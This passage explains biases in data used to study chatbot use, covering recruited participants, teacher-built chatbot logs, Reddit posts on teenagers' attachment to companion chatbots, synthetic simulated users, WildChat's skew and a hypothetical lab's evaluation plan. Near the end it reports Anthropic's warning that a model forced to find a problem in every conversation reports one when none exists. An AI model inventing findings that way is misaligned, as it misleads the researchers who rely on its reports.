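Data from recruited participants is also skewed, because researchers often tell them what to discuss. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* analysed 7,463 PRISM conversations, and in 61% of them participants were following instructions to talk about values or controversial subjects. Logs from a new tool can contain a lot of testing. In *EduWild* (2026), a collection from chatbots that teachers built, 48% of the 1,726 conversations came from the chatbots' authors or other teachers on the same course. The researchers left these out when they studied failures.

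When researchers cannot get private conversations, some use public posts about them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studies teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots through Reddit, and 9,172 of its quotations come from a single forum about Character.AI. The posts can show how teenagers describe their attachment, including feelings a chat log might not reveal, but not what the chatbot said to encourage it. Teenagers who see no problem also have less reason to post.

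Developers can also generate synthetic conversations by training a model to play a user and having it talk to a chatbot thousands of times. This is inexpensive and exposes nobody's messages directly. But if the simulated user was trained on WildChat, it will tend to behave like WildChat's users, and it is unlikely to produce odd misunderstandings that were missing from its training data. Such tests can find failures, but developers need real logs to learn how common those failures are.

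#### How well the substitutes predict real use

In Anthropic's pilot, some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to real Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's skew towards casual and creative use. The researchers could not see the problem by reading the Claude conversations, so they had to rely on Anthropic's guidance to interpret the results.

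The same skew could affect studies that use WildChat to describe a whole country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on 37,845 WildChat conversations. All of them come from people who accepted free access in return for their data and so may not be typical of Australian users.

Two public collections can also give different results for reasons other than how users behave. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares *ShareChat* with WildChat but cautions that they differ in how people joined, where they lived, which models answered and how the data preserve the answers. If people question a chatbot's claims more often in one collection, any of these differences could be the reason.

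Findings from one company's data do not fully apply to another chatbot's users either. In the June 2026 report, personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, well below the share of non-work messages that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT.

### What the invented lab's collection would add

The lab has 200,000 conversations, far fewer than WildChat, but it knows which ones came from the same person. It can study whether people learn to write clearer requests after being misunderstood, and whether misunderstandings are more common late at night. With WildChat, researchers can only guess from hashed IP addresses who wrote what, and the dataset has no phone logs.

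The lab should test the fine-tuned model on at least two collections with different skews to find out whether its results apply beyond its volunteers. Suppose the model detected 60% of misinterpreted requests before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it detects 75% in conversations from volunteers left out of the training, 72% in conversations from public links and 62% in WildChat. The lab should report all three figures, because an average would hide the difference, and then read the WildChat failures to see whether they come from repeated prompts, other languages or a real weakness.

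If a company offered to run the lab's question on the company's own logs, the lab should include "no misunderstanding" as a possible answer. Anthropic warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will report one even when there is none.
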